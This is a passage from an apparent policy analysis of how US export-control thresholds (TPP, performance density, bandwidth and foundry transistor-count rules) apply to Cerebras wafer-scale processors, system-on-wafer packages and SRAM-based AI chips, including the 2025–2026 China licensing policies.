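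This matters for system-on-wafer designs, where the carrier can be as large as a Cerebras chip. If a maker mounts 40 dies of 500 square millimetres on such a carrier, the applicable area is 20,000 square millimetres, less than half the size of the carrier. A carrier with its own transistors is harder to classify. Its area doesn't count if the transistors are planar, but it probably does if they are non-planar and do some of the processing.

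### Chips with no applicable area

A chip made entirely with planar transistors has an applicable die area of zero, so its performance density, which is TPP divided by that area, is undefined. This gap doesn't matter if the chip's TPP is 4,800 or more, as a planar wafer's almost certainly would be. The entry has no instructions for handling an undefined density when TPP is between 1,600 and 4,800.

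The more natural reading is that a chip with zero applicable die area has no performance density, so it can't meet any row that requires one. This also fits the apparent aim of the definition, which singles out silicon made on modern processes. One could argue instead that density grows without limit as the area approaches zero, which would put the chip in tier .a.

The formula can give odd results for packages that combine planar and non-planar dies. Suppose a maker packages a planar processor that has a TPP of 2,000 with a non-planar communication die of 50 square millimetres. If the small die counts as logic, the applicable area is 50 square millimetres and the density is 40, twice that of an H100. Adding the small die would move the processor from no tier to tier .a. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) probably did not intend this result, which arises because the TPP covers every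 processing unit but the area covers only some of the silicon. BIS said it knew of no single dies that mix planar and non-planar transistors, and offered to respond to concrete examples.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have addressed these cases when it corrected the rule in April 2024. The correction it described for 3A090 removed a reference to a nonexistent note. BIS also required exporters who use the notification procedure to state a chip's performance density. Exporters may not know this figure if another company designed the chip, in which case, according to the earlier answers, they can authorise BIS to ask the designer.

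## One chip or many: what the rules count as an integrated circuit

Entry 3A090 sets its limits per integrated circuit, the formal name for a chip. Whether an exporter has to add up the performance of a whole wafer therefore depends on whether the wafer counts as one circuit or many.

### The legal definitions

The regulations define several kinds of integrated circuit but not the term itself. Entry 3A090 refers readers to a list of examples under entry 3A001, an older entry for electronic components, and that list includes monolithic, multichip, hybrid and three-dimensional circuits. Part 772 of the regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, describes each kind:

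- A monolithic integrated circuit is a set of circuit elements, such as transistors, in or on "a single semiconducting piece of material". The elements must perform the function of a circuit and must be "indivisibly associated".
- A multichip integrated circuit is two or more monolithic circuits "bonded to a common substrate".
- A hybrid integrated circuit combines chips, or chips and other electronic parts, using typical chip-production methods. At least one of the parts is bare, and the whole is replaceable as a unit but not normally possible to take apart.
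- A three-dimensional integrated circuit is a collection of dies or transistor layers with connections that run right through a die, a layer or a carrier.

A substrate is "a sheet of base material", with or without a wiring pattern, on or within which chips can sit. None of these definitions limits the size of the circuit or the number of dies in it.

### A wafer, a carrier and a circuit board

The Cerebras wafer is a monolithic integrated circuit under the legal test, which is whether the elements share one piece of material. Cerebras never separates the rectangles printed on the wafer, so an exporter cannot treat each one as its own circuit. Cutting them apart would also break the wiring between them. Engineers often describe the wafer differently. For example, *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-Based Systems* (Kundu, Kaur and colleagues, 2025)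 describes the technology as merging multiple dies on a single wafer.

A system-on-wafer design also counts as one integrated circuit, but as a multichip one, because each die is a monolithic circuit and the carrier to which the dies are bonded is a substrate. Its TPP is the combined TPP of all its dies.

An ordinary circuit board is a sheet of material with a wiring pattern and chips on it, so it also fits the definition of a substrate. If soldering counted as bonding, a server board with eight processors could be one integrated circuit with eight times the TPP of a single processor. Servers typically hold eight of Nvidia's H20s, with a combined TPP of about 19,000, and Nvidia could export the H20 to China only because each chip counted separately.

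The definitions give some support to Nvidia's reading. A multichip circuit consists of monolithic circuits, which are bare dies, whereas a board usually carries finished packages. The regulations have a separate term, electronic assembly, for connected components that are replaceable as a unit and "normally capable of being disassembled". A technician can replace a faulty processor on a board, but removing a die from a silicon carrier would usually ruin it.

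Another definition in part 772 supports the same conclusion. It allows a microprocessor to be a set of chips designed to work together as one. Entry 3A090 has no such provision, which suggests that separate packages count separately even if they are useful only in combination.

A carrier with replaceable dies might count as one chip for export licensing but not for customs. The international customs classification, reproduced on the World Customs Organization's site WCO Trade Tools, requires the chips in a multichip circuit to be combined "to all intents and purposes indivisibly", which would exclude such a carrier. The export definition of a multichip circuit requires only that the chips be bonded to a common substrate.

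### Computers that contain a controlled chip

Entry 4A090 covers complete computers such as a CS-3. The April 2024 text from the Bureau of Industry and Security applies it to computers, electronic assemblies and components with integrated circuits, "any of which meets or exceeds the limits" in 3A090, so one such chip is enough. A CS-3 falls in 4A090.a because its wafer is in tier .a of 3A090, and a CS-4 with three wafers falls in the same paragraph. The entry would also cover a spare wafer outside the cabinet, mounted with its power and cooling parts, because it would still be a component containing a controlled chip.

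Entry 4A090 doesn't add together the performance of separate chips. A server with eight H20s is outside the entry because no single chip reaches a limit, even though the server's combined TPP is about four times 4,800.

Other parts of the regulations do add together the performance of multiple chips. Entry 4A003.c covers electronic assemblies designed to combine processors so that their total exceeds 70 weighted teraflops. This older measure is based on arithmetic with numbers of at least 64 bits, much longer than those AI chips mostly use. The definition of a supercomputer also applies to a whole system. It covers any system that fits within 41,600 cubic feet, about the size of a large computer room, and reaches 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 petaflops at 32 bits.

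A licence application must also state the total TPP of all the integrated circuits in each item, according to the application rules republished by CustomsMobile, a site that carries US trade regulations. For a three-wafer CS-4, the total is between 1.2 and 1.5 million. Reviewers consider this total only after the thresholds for individual chips have triggered a licence requirement. If eight-chip H20 servers needed no licence, their exporter would not have to report their combined TPP of 19,000.

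### Cutting up a wafer

To see how much depends on keeping the wafer whole, suppose Cerebras cut it into the rectangles that the scanner printed. The design is usually described as a 12-by-7 grid of 84 rectangles. Dividing a 215-millimetre square that way gives pieces of about 18 by 31 millimetres, which fit inside the scanner's 26-by-33-millimetre field. Each piece would be about 550 square millimetres, somewhat smaller than the 800-square-millimetre dies used for comparison earlier.

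Dividing the estimated TPP of each wafer by 84 gives the following results for pieces sold to data centres:

| Silicon | TPP of the whole wafer | Tier | TPP of one piece | Density | Tier of one piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-2 | about 120,000 | .a | about 1,425 | 2.6 | neither |
| WSE-3 in a CS-3 | 202,000 to 253,000 | .a | 2,400 to 3,000 | 4.4 to 5.5 | .b |
| WSE-3 in a CS-4 | 400,000 to 500,000 | .a | 4,800 to 6,000 | 8.7 to 10.8 | .a |

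A piece of a WSE-2 has a TPP below 1,600, the lowest TPP threshold in 3A090, so it is in neither tier. A piece of a WSE-3 at its CS-3 speed is in tier .b. The lower estimate of its TPP is almost exactly 2,400, the threshold for paragraph 3A090.b.1, but the piece would be in tier .b even if it fell just short, because paragraph 3A090.b.2 covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density in this range. At the CS-4's clock speed, each piece is dense enough for tier .a on its own.

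These results would also hold with 63 rectangles instead of 84, which is the fewest that can cover the square given the size of the scanner's field. With 63, each piece of a WSE-2 would have a TPP of 1,900, but its density of 2.6 would still keep it out of both tiers. The pieces of the WSE-3 would stay in the same tiers.

If Cerebras cut a WSE-3 running at its CS-3 speed into 160 pieces of about 290 square millimetres, each piece would have a TPP below 1,600 on either estimate and so would be in neither tier. The same would be true of a wafer running at the CS-4's speed if it were cut into 320 pieces.

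Nobody could cut up a finished wafer this way and sell the pieces. Each piece would have severed wires along its edges and would lack the circuits it needs to communicate with other devices. A manufacturer would have to redesign the rectangle as a separate chip, and the added circuits would take up area and slightly lower its density. The comparison still shows how the rules treat the same amount of computing in two forms.

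The difference can determine whether an exporter needs an individual licence. Chips in tier .b can qualify for the licence exception Advanced Computing Authorized, which the Bureau of Industry and Security split off from Notified Advanced Computing in 2024. It allows exports to countries in groups D:1 and D:4, other than Macau and countries under an arms embargo, without notifying the bureau first. The exporter must have a written purchase order and comply with the usual restrictions on particular users and uses. The 84 pieces of a WSE-3 could go to such a country under this exception, while the whole wafer would need an individual licence.

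Marketing also matters more for the pieces than for the whole wafer, because the Bureau of Industry and Security excludes chips with a total processing performance below 4,800 that are not meant for data centres. A WSE-3 rectangle developed as a chip for robots or desktop computers would be in neither tier, and a computer containing it would be outside 4A090 too. The whole wafer is covered however Cerebras markets it. Separate presumptions apply when the exporter is the factory that made the chip.

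Even at the CS-4's clock speed, where the pieces are in tier .a like the whole wafer, cutting the wafer would help with sales to China. A piece with a TPP of 6,000 is well below the 21,000 limit for case-by-case review and could qualify if it also met the memory limit, while the whole wafer faces a presumption of denial.

However, other conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) would make it hard to create pieces only for the Chinese market. The chip must have been commercially available in the United States when the rule came out, and shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. A US laboratory independent of the seller must also test the chips before export.

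### Joining dies

Cutting a wafer and joining dies follow the same arithmetic. If *n* identical dies each have a TPP of *T* and an applicable area of *A*, the joined chip has:

- TPP = *n* × *T*
- performance density = (*n* × *T*) ÷ (*n* × *A*) = *T* ÷ *A*

Joining dies therefore multiplies TPP and leaves density unchanged, as long as the carrier adds no applicable die area of its own. The density of a single die determines at what total TPP the joined chip enters each tier:

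| Density of each die | Total TPP for tier .b | Total TPP for tier .a |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | does not apply | 4,800 |
| 1.6 to below 3.2 | 2,400 | 4,800 |
| 3.2 to below 5.92 | 1,600 | 4,800 |
| 5.92 or more | does not apply | 1,600 |

Each piece of the WSE-2 has a TPP of 1,425 and a density of 2.6, so a single piece is in neither tier .a nor tier .b. Two joined pieces have a TPP of 2,850 and are in tier .b, as are three. Four have a TPP of 5,700 and are in tier .a, as is the full wafer of 84 pieces.

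The H20, a commercial chip in neither tier, gives a similar result. If Nvidia bonded two H20 dies to one carrier, the package would have a TPP of about 4,740 and be in tier .b. With three dies, it would be in tier .a. Eight H20s in separate packages on a server board remain in neither tier, even though the board has far more computing power than the three-die package.

### System-on-wafer designs

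TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Cerebras's wafers, also offers a way to build a wafer-sized processor from separate dies. It tests the dies first and uses only the good ones, so the design doesn't need to route around defects as the Cerebras wafer does. The first version, InFO_SoW, contains processor dies without high-bandwidth memory. In 2025 TSMC announced SoW-X, which can include this memory, with volume production planned for 2027.

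The best-known product of this kind was the training tile for Dojo, a supercomputer that Tesla designed to train its driving software. Each tile combined 25 of Tesla's D1 dies using TSMC's packaging. When Tesla presented the D1 in 2021, it gave an area of 645 square millimetres and a speed of 362 teraflops at 16 bits. Those figures give these results:

| | TPP | Applicable die area | Density | Tier |
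|---|---|---|---|---|
| One D1 die | about 5,800 | 645 mm² | 9.0 | .a |
| Tile of 25 dies | about 145,000 | 16,125 mm² | 9.0 | .a |

The tile has a slightly higher TPP than a WSE-2 and uses about a third as much silicon. Joining the dies did not change their tier, because a single D1's TPP already exceeds 4,800. The same will be true of most system-on-wafer products, since a company that pays for such expensive packaging is likely to use its fastest dies. Packaging would change the tier mainly for slower dies in tier .b or neither tier, such as chips designed to comply with the export rules.

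Tesla built the Dojo tiles for its own use and disbanded the team behind them in August 2025, so Dojo never became a test of these rules.

InFO_SoW also raises a question about the definition of a multichip circuit. TSMC embeds the dies in a moulded disc and builds the wiring over them, and it says the method uses no substrate. But the regulations define a substrate as a sheet of material on which "or within which" chips can sit, and a moulded disc fits that description. It is less clear whether embedding a die counts as bonding it. If it doesn't, the assembly might still be a hybrid integrated circuit, since the method uses chip-production techniques and the result can't normally be taken apart.

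Neither the definitions in part 772 nor the text of 3A090 mentions wafer-sized packages. BIS's 2023 answers on die area cover packages that combine chiplets, and their logic extends to larger packages, but they don't address how large a package can be before it stops being one chip. A manufacturer can ask BIS for a formal classification. BIS doesn't normally publish these, so it may have settled the question privately for a particular product.

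### Should the rules count a whole wafer as one chip?

Comparing a WSE-2 with 50 H20s shows the case against doing so most clearly. Both have a total TPP of about 120,000, and their densities are similar. Under the thresholds alone, the wafer is in tier .a and the H20s are in neither tier, although a buyer could connect them into a cluster with the same peak speed. BIS added the density measure to prevent this kind of substitution. If the aim is to limit how much computing power a buyer can accumulate, it is odd for the result to depend on how many chips the silicon is divided into.

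The main reply is that 50 connected chips are not equivalent to one wafer. Chips training an AI model together must constantly exchange data, and they often sit idle while they wait for it. Kundu and colleagues put the total communication capacity within a WSE-2 at 220 petabits per second, or about 27 million gigabytes per second. An H100 exchanges data with other processors at up to 900 gigabytes per second. This comparison overstates the wafer's advantage, because the wafer's total includes short links between neighbouring cores, while the H100's figure excludes its internal links. But data still moves much faster between rectangles on a wafer than out of a chip's package.

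TPP doesn't measure better communication, though. Kundu and colleagues compare two CS-3s, which use 46 kilowatts, with 32 H100s, which use 41.6 kilowatts and take up about the same rack space. They credit the two CS-3s with 250 petaflops at 16 bits, but that is Cerebras's sparse figure. The dense estimates put the two wafers at 25 to 32 petaflops, compared with the 32 petaflops listed for the H100s. The two racks therefore have a similar total TPP, so any advantage the wafers have must come from something else, such as communication or memory.

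A wafer with slow links between its dies would have the same TPP as one with fast links. Nvidia's B200s can exchange data at 1.8 terabytes per second through cables and switches, yet each still counts as a separate chip. Whether dies share a piece of silicon or a carrier is only a rough guide to how well they communicate, but an exporter can usually check this by looking at the package, without measuring anything.

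The reply is a good reason to treat a whole wafer more strictly than one of its pieces. It is a weaker defence of the 4,800 threshold, because four joined pieces of a WSE-2 already exceed it. Those four pieces cover 2,200 square millimetres, not much more than the two dies in a B200 package, so they gain little from wafer-scale integration.

BIS could treat wafers and clusters more equally by adding up TPP across a whole machine, much as 4A003.c does with its older measure. To stop exporters from shipping the parts separately, it would also need to cover boards designed to be combined, as 4A003.c does. But a machine-wide limit of 4,800 would cover any server with three or more H20s. To leave an eight-chip H20 server uncontrolled, the limit would have to be about 19,000, which is still less than a sixth of a WSE-2's TPP.

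## Bandwidth limits and processors that keep memory on the wafer

TPP and performance density both measure arithmetic. AI work also depends on bandwidth, the amount of data that can move between two places each second, because a processor without data to work on sits idle. US export rules first limited the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other processors, and later the rate at which it reads from memory chips.

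Both limits suit a conventional design, in which a processor relies on separate memory chips and exchanges data with its neighbours. A Cerebras wafer does nearly all of this internally. *DABench-LLM* (2026), a benchmarking paper, puts the WSE-2's on-chip memory bandwidth at 20 petabytes per second. HPCwire's *Cerebras Doubles AI Performance with Second-Gen 7nm Wafer Scale Engine* (2021) reports that the CS-2 computer connects to the outside world through twelve 100-gigabit Ethernet links. In gigabytes per second (GB/s), the WSE-2's data rates are:

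| Path | Bandwidth |
|---|---|
| Between cores on the wafer | about 27,000,000 GB/s |
| Between cores and on-chip memory | 20,000,000 GB/s |
| In and out of the CS-2, both directions together | 300 GB/s |

### The 600 GB/s test

The first version of 3A090 took effect on 21 October 2022 and required a licence only for China. It covered chips that reached 4,800 on an early version of TPP and had what the Bureau of Industry and Security called an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" of at least 600 GB/s over all inputs and outputs. In a briefing, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2022), the official in charge of export administration, confirmed that the restrictions applied only to chips that met both conditions.

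The transfer rate added up traffic in both directions but excluded traffic to volatile memories, such as DRAM, which lose their contents without power. Traffic to memory built into the chip didn't count either, since data moving within a chip doesn't cross an input or output. The test therefore measured how well a chip could work with other processors in a cluster.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. These had the same arithmetic performance and memory bandwidth as the A100 and H100, but Nvidia cut the links between chips to 400 GB/s. *Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of these chips to China.

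Cerebras would not have needed to change anything. The calculation for the CS-2 is:

- 12 links × 100 gigabits = 1,200 gigabits, or 150 gigabytes, per second in each direction
- 150 × 2 = 300 GB/s

That is half the limit, but these links belong to the computer, while the test applied to the chip. In their article on the CS-4, Xie and colleagues describe a card that uses an FPGA, a type of programmable chip, to convert Cerebras's own wafer signals to standard Ethernet. They call the card an upgrade, so earlier systems presumably used something similar. Because an FPGA is an integrated circuit and not a volatile memory, the rate that mattered legally was the one between the wafer and these cards. The Ethernet figure is only a stand-in for that rate.

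To reach 600 GB/s, the wafer's connections to the cards would have needed twice the capacity of the Ethernet links behind them. Engineers usually leave some margin, but most of that extra capacity would have been wasted. The entry also covered chips "programmable to have" the necessary transfer rate, and the wiring between cores could carry data that fast. Shah and colleagues explain that a core on the WSE-3 can pass 32 bits to a neighbour in each clock cycle. At 875 MHz, the 762 cores along a short side of the grid could together send about 2,700 GB/s towards the edge. But reprogramming a wafer does not add physical connections, so this wording probably made no difference.

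Based on the published link speeds, the WSE-2 was probably outside 3A090, and the CS-2 outside 4A090, for almost 13 months. This is an inference, not a BIS ruling. SemiAnalysis's *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, September 2023) likewise stated that China could import a wafer-scale chip under the rules then in force, but it did not name Cerebras or show a calculation.

Under this version of the rules, an A100 needed a licence for export to China, but a WSE-2 with 24 times its TPP probably didn't. Ordinary chips need fast external links because a large AI model has to be spread over many of them. A wafer already contains the equivalent of a small cluster, so it can be powerful with much slower links. No other version of the rules clearly favoured a wafer-scale processor over the same computing power in smaller chips.

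Other controls still applied to the WSE-2. The 2022 rule created a lower tier, 3A991.p, for chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second or have a transfer rate of at least 150 GB/s. The WSE-2 easily met the performance threshold, but the tier required licences for antiterrorism reasons, and that requirement did not generally extend to China. BIS also restricted sales to 28 Chinese organisations and exports for use in Chinese supercomputers. The supercomputer threshold was 200 petaflops at 32 bits. A CS-2 performs about 1.9, so a buyer would have needed about 107 in one installation to reach it.

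Cerebras does not seem to have used the gap. In November 2023 its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, accused Nvidia of following the letter of the rules but not their spirit. *Cerebras Boss Calls Nvidia ‘Un-American’ for Sanctions-Swerving GPUs*, the Tom's Hardware article on his remarks, reports that Cerebras had done no business in China even before the controls.

### Why the test ended

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would remove "interconnect bandwidth" from the parameters for restricted chips, effective 16 November. It cited public comments, recent technology and its own analysis of how the first rule had worked. The A800 and H800 were the obvious targets. Without the bandwidth parameter, their processing performance was enough to bring them under 3A090, as was the WSE-2's.

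A commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how to calculate the transfer rate over all inputs and outputs. In the rule, BIS replied that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry, but the revised entry doesn't contain it. The reply looks like a leftover from an earlier draft, and the text of the entry takes precedence. BIS therefore dropped the test without settling how to apply it to a chip like the WSE-2, whose signals pass through a converter before they leave the machine.

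Reviving the 600 GB/s test would be less favourable to newer Cerebras systems. Xie and colleagues report that the CS-4 doubles each wafer's external bandwidth. If the CS-3 had the same 300 GB/s as the CS-2, the CS-4 would have 600 GB/s, exactly the old limit. StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* describes new links that connect wafers in adjacent systems without a switch. Traffic on those links would clearly have counted as traffic between processors.

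### High-bandwidth memory and the H20

Nvidia's H20 has a memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, more than the H100's 3,350 GB/s, despite its low TPP. Patel, Xie and colleagues had predicted in October 2023 that Nvidia could not design another worthwhile chip for China under the new rules, but within weeks Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had the H20 ready for Chinese server makers.

Memory bandwidth is especially important for generating text because a language model produces its answer in small pieces called tokens, and the hardware has to read most of the model from memory for each one. After the transfer test was removed, 3A090 had no bandwidth limit, so the H20's fast memory did not affect its classification.

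The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first dealt with memory sold separately. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory, which BIS said advanced AI models need for its capacity and bandwidth. Exporters had to comply from 31 December 2024.

The new paragraph, 3A090.c, uses a measure called memory bandwidth density:

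memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the memory package or stack in square millimetres

The control covers memory with a density above 2, which makes it harder for Chinese companies to obtain memory for their own AI chips. It does not cover memory that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor, because the rules classify the whole package by the processor's performance. The control therefore did not affect the H20.

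Cerebras wafers contain no high-bandwidth memory. The same formula doesn't apply to them, because 3A090.c covers DRAM and the wafer is a processor with built-in SRAM. If it did apply, the WSE-3's 21,000,000 GB/s over 46,225 square millimetres would give a density of about 454 GB/s per square millimetre, more than 200 times the limit.

SRAM is also a very different product from high-bandwidth memory. The WSE-3 gets its bandwidth by giving each core 48 kilobytes of SRAM next to its arithmetic circuits, as Belli and De Sensi describe. This memory is fast but takes up a great deal of silicon. A stack of high-bandwidth memory covering roughly 100 square millimetres can hold 24 GB, more than half as much as the entire wafer.

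In April 2025 the US government turned to the H20 itself. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that it now needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government imposed this by notifying companies directly, without changing the thresholds in 3A090. The Financial Times reported the numbers from a message that Intel sent to Chinese customers. A chip needed a licence if it reached any of these:

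- 1,400 GB/s of total DRAM bandwidth
- 1,100 GB/s of input and output bandwidth
- 1,700 GB/s for the two combined

With external links of about 300 GB/s and no DRAM on the wafer, a WSE-2 would have reached none of the new bandwidth limits. This made no difference to Cerebras, because the WSE-2's TPP had already put it in tier .a. But a processor with smaller dies and the same kind of memory could stay below both the old and new limits. The government began issuing licences for the H20 in August 2025.

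### The January 2026 policy for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added memory bandwidth to its published review policy in January 2026, when it made chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s eligible for case-by-case review for export to China. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and DRAM bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s, so BIS seems to have set both limits just high enough to include it.

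The DRAM bandwidth figure includes memory inside the chip's package and separate memory chips outside it. If a processor reaches some DRAM remotely, over links that also carry other traffic, the exporter can count that bandwidth as interconnect bandwidth instead, but must include it in one of the two figures.

The policy caps DRAM bandwidth but not interconnect bandwidth, which creates a possible loophole. A designer could put fast memory behind an interconnect and nominally stay below the 6,500 GB/s DRAM limit. But applicants must still state the interconnect bandwidth, and BIS can refuse a licence under case-by-case review.

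Cerebras systems use DRAM outside the wafer. Shah and colleagues report that a typical installation has units called MemoryX with one to a few terabytes, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* gives a maximum of 1.2 petabytes. The wafer reaches this memory over its network links. If a CS-3 has the same links as a CS-2, its bandwidth to external DRAM can't exceed about 300 GB/s, which is less than 5% of the ceiling, whichever figure the exporter counts it in.

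The WSE-3's on-chip memory bandwidth is about 3,200 times the ceiling for DRAM bandwidth, but none of it counts as DRAM bandwidth. StorageReview lists 129.6 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth for the CS-4's three wafers, or 43.2 for each. Each wafer therefore has about twice the memory bandwidth of the WSE-3, and Cerebras achieved this without adding any DRAM bandwidth.

So the TPP ceiling is what keeps the WSE-3 out of case-by-case review. At its CS-3 speed, the wafer exceeds the ceiling of 21,000 by a factor of roughly ten, and Cerebras would have to run it at about 91 MHz to get below the limit. If memory speed fell in proportion, the wafer would still have around 2 petabytes per second of on-chip bandwidth, some 300 times the DRAM ceiling. A new, slower version would still fail the policy's requirement that a product already have been sold in the United States.

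### Smaller chips with SRAM

A chip of ordinary size can keep its data in SRAM and stay below the TPP ceiling. Groq, an American company, and Graphcore, a British one, have sold such chips for AI. The table compares these chips with the hypothetical pieces of a Cerebras wafer cut into 84 rectangles.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Tier | On-chip memory | On-chip bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece of a WSE-2 | about 1,425 | 2.6 | neither | 0.48 GB | 238,000 GB/s |
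| Piece of a WSE-3 at CS-3 speed | 2,400 to 3,000 | 4.4 to 5.5 | .b | 0.52 GB | 250,000 GB/s |
| Graphcore GC200 | about 4,000 | 4.9 | .b | 0.9 GB | 47,500 GB/s |
| Groq, first generation | about 6,000 | 8.3 | .a | 0.23 GB | 80,000 GB/s |

All four have TPPs far below 21,000 and little or no DRAM bandwidth. On these figures alone, each could qualify for case-by-case review or would need no licence under 3A090. The first-generation Groq chip reads its memory at about twelve times the policy's limit for DRAM bandwidth.

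The ordinary thresholds can still cover chips like these. The 2022 version of 3A090 didn't cover Graphcore's GC200 because the chip's TPP was below the required 4,800, but the October 2023 thresholds put it in tier .b. The next month, Graphcore said it was significantly scaling back its operations in China and blamed the new US rules.

The rules are most permissive for a chip below both tiers, like the piece of a WSE-2. Nvidia's H20 was also below both tiers, but its DRAM bandwidth made it subject to the April 2025 licence requirement. A chip below both tiers that gets its bandwidth from SRAM could avoid that requirement if its external links were slow enough.

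The main argument against treating this as a serious gap is SRAM's small capacity. A language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 GB, which just fits in the 141 GB of memory on a single H200. Holding it in SRAM would take around 295 pieces of a WSE-2 or more than 600 first-generation Groq chips. Storing the parameters at 8 bits would halve these counts, but the buyer would still need hundreds of chips for one copy of the model, plus the equipment to connect them.

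That also means it needs a lot of silicon. The 295 pieces would use about three and a half 7 nm wafers and have a combined TPP of around 420,000. A buyer who could import that many uncontrolled chips would gain a lot of processing performance as well as memory bandwidth. Per-chip thresholds already leave this gap, and the DRAM definition widens it.

Capacity is less of an obstacle for a company that needs very fast answers from a fairly small model. A model with 8 billion parameters stored at 8 bits would fit in about 17 pieces of a WSE-2. Their combined on-chip bandwidth would be about 4 petabytes per second, roughly a thousand times that of an H20. No real program would use all of that bandwidth, but even a small fraction would exceed what the DRAM ceiling allows on a single chip.

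BIS could try to close the gap by adding SRAM to the bandwidth limit. But almost every modern processor has some SRAM, mostly as caches that hold recently used data. The MI325X has a 256-megabyte cache with a peak bandwidth of about 17,000 GB/s, so a combined limit of 6,500 GB/s would exclude it, even though it is one of the two chips BIS named as examples of what the policy should allow. Exempting chips with little on-chip memory wouldn't solve this, because the MI325X's cache is larger than the entire memory of a first-generation Groq chip. BIS would need to distinguish a cache from memory that holds the model itself, and that distinction depends partly on the software.

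## Transistor counts and wafer-scale chips made for or in China

The measures described so far work only if the exporter knows how fast a chip is. A foundry, which manufactures chips designed by others, often doesn't know. It receives the design as a file of shapes to print, and its contract may forbid it to analyse the file. A customer buying for a restricted company can understate the chip's performance.

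In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security told foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the 3A090 thresholds. In January 2025, it issued a rule based on the manufacturing process and the number of transistors in the finished package, both of which are easier to check than performance.

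### The foundry presumption

The rule applies to logic chips made on a 16/14 nm or finer process, and to any logic chip with non-planar transistors. A foundry or packaging company that exports such a chip must presume that the chip is in tier .a and meant for data centres. Unless the company can overcome that presumption, it needs a licence wherever a tier .a chip would need one.

Nobody else has to make this presumption. Cerebras, for example, classifies its own exports by their performance. The presumption also doesn't apply to finished computers in entry 4A090, so it mainly affects foundries shipping chips to designers or packaging companies.

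The January 2025 rule gave three ways to overcome the presumption:

- An approved or authorised designer provides a data sheet or other statement of the chip's TPP and performance density, showing that it is not in tier .a.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the package is below a transistor limit.
- An approved packaging company packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

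Approved designers are companies that the US government has vetted. The original list had 33, including Nvidia, Tesla and Cerebras. Authorised designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or a partner country, have no parent company in Macau or a D:5 country, and agree to supply information that the foundry passes to BIS. From 31 December 2026, a designer must also have applied to become an approved designer to count as authorised, and authorised status lasts only 180 days from the application. This change was due on 13 April, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed it.

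Approval doesn't change the WSE-3's classification. Cerebras can't truthfully state that the wafer is outside tier .a, so its approved status helps only with slower chips.

### How to count the transistors

The count starts with each advanced logic die in the package:

approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × die area

The density is the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. Real designs usually have fewer, so this method tends to overestimate. If the result is below the limit, the foundry can stop there. If it is above, the foundry can use design-checking software to estimate the number of transistors from the layout file. Adding up the counts for all the advanced logic dies gives the package's aggregated count, which must be below these limits:

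| Year of export | Package with high-bandwidth memory | Package without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | no higher limit stated |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The 2028 row reflects an apparent drafting error in the rule. Read literally, the rule would lower the limit for packages without high-bandwidth memory back to 30 billion transistors for a year before raising it to 40 billion. As first published, one paragraph of the rule also required foundries to presume control for packages "below" the limits, but the introduction uses "exceeding", the only wording that makes sense.

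The process makes a large difference to how much silicon fits under the limit. The table uses round densities close to those commonly quoted for TSMC's processes:

| Process | Assumed density per mm² | Logic area at 30 billion | Count for a 46,225 mm² wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 30 million | 1,000 mm² | 1.4 trillion |
| 7 nm | 90 million | 333 mm² | 4.2 trillion |
| 5 nm | 140 million | 214 mm² | 6.5 trillion |

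The largest ordinary-sized 16 nm die is below the limit, but a wafer-scale processor made on any of these processes exceeds it many times over.

### The rule in December 2026

The presumption is still in force. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave designers in places where AI chips need a licence fewer ways to overcome it. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and whether it applies depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. The bureau mentions no change to the transistor limits in its summary.

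TSMC could previously check whether a Chinese customer's design fell outside the controls. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC can no longer do this for affected customers and has halted their orders at 16 nm and below unless they obtain US licences. The approved list includes no mainland Chinese designers, so the transistor-count exemption appears to be unavailable to an unlicensed Chinese designer at any transistor count.

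The change affects more than AI chips. The 16 and 14 nm processes are about a decade old, and Morales (2026) warns in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* of consequences for smartphone, television and car chips.

### A wafer ordered for a Chinese customer

Even before November, a Chinese customer couldn't have used the transistor-count exemption for a chip like the WSE-3. Cerebras gives the WSE-3's transistor count as 4 trillion, about 133 times the 30-billion limit. If the wafer were divided into 84 rectangles, each would have about 48 billion transistors, still over the limit.

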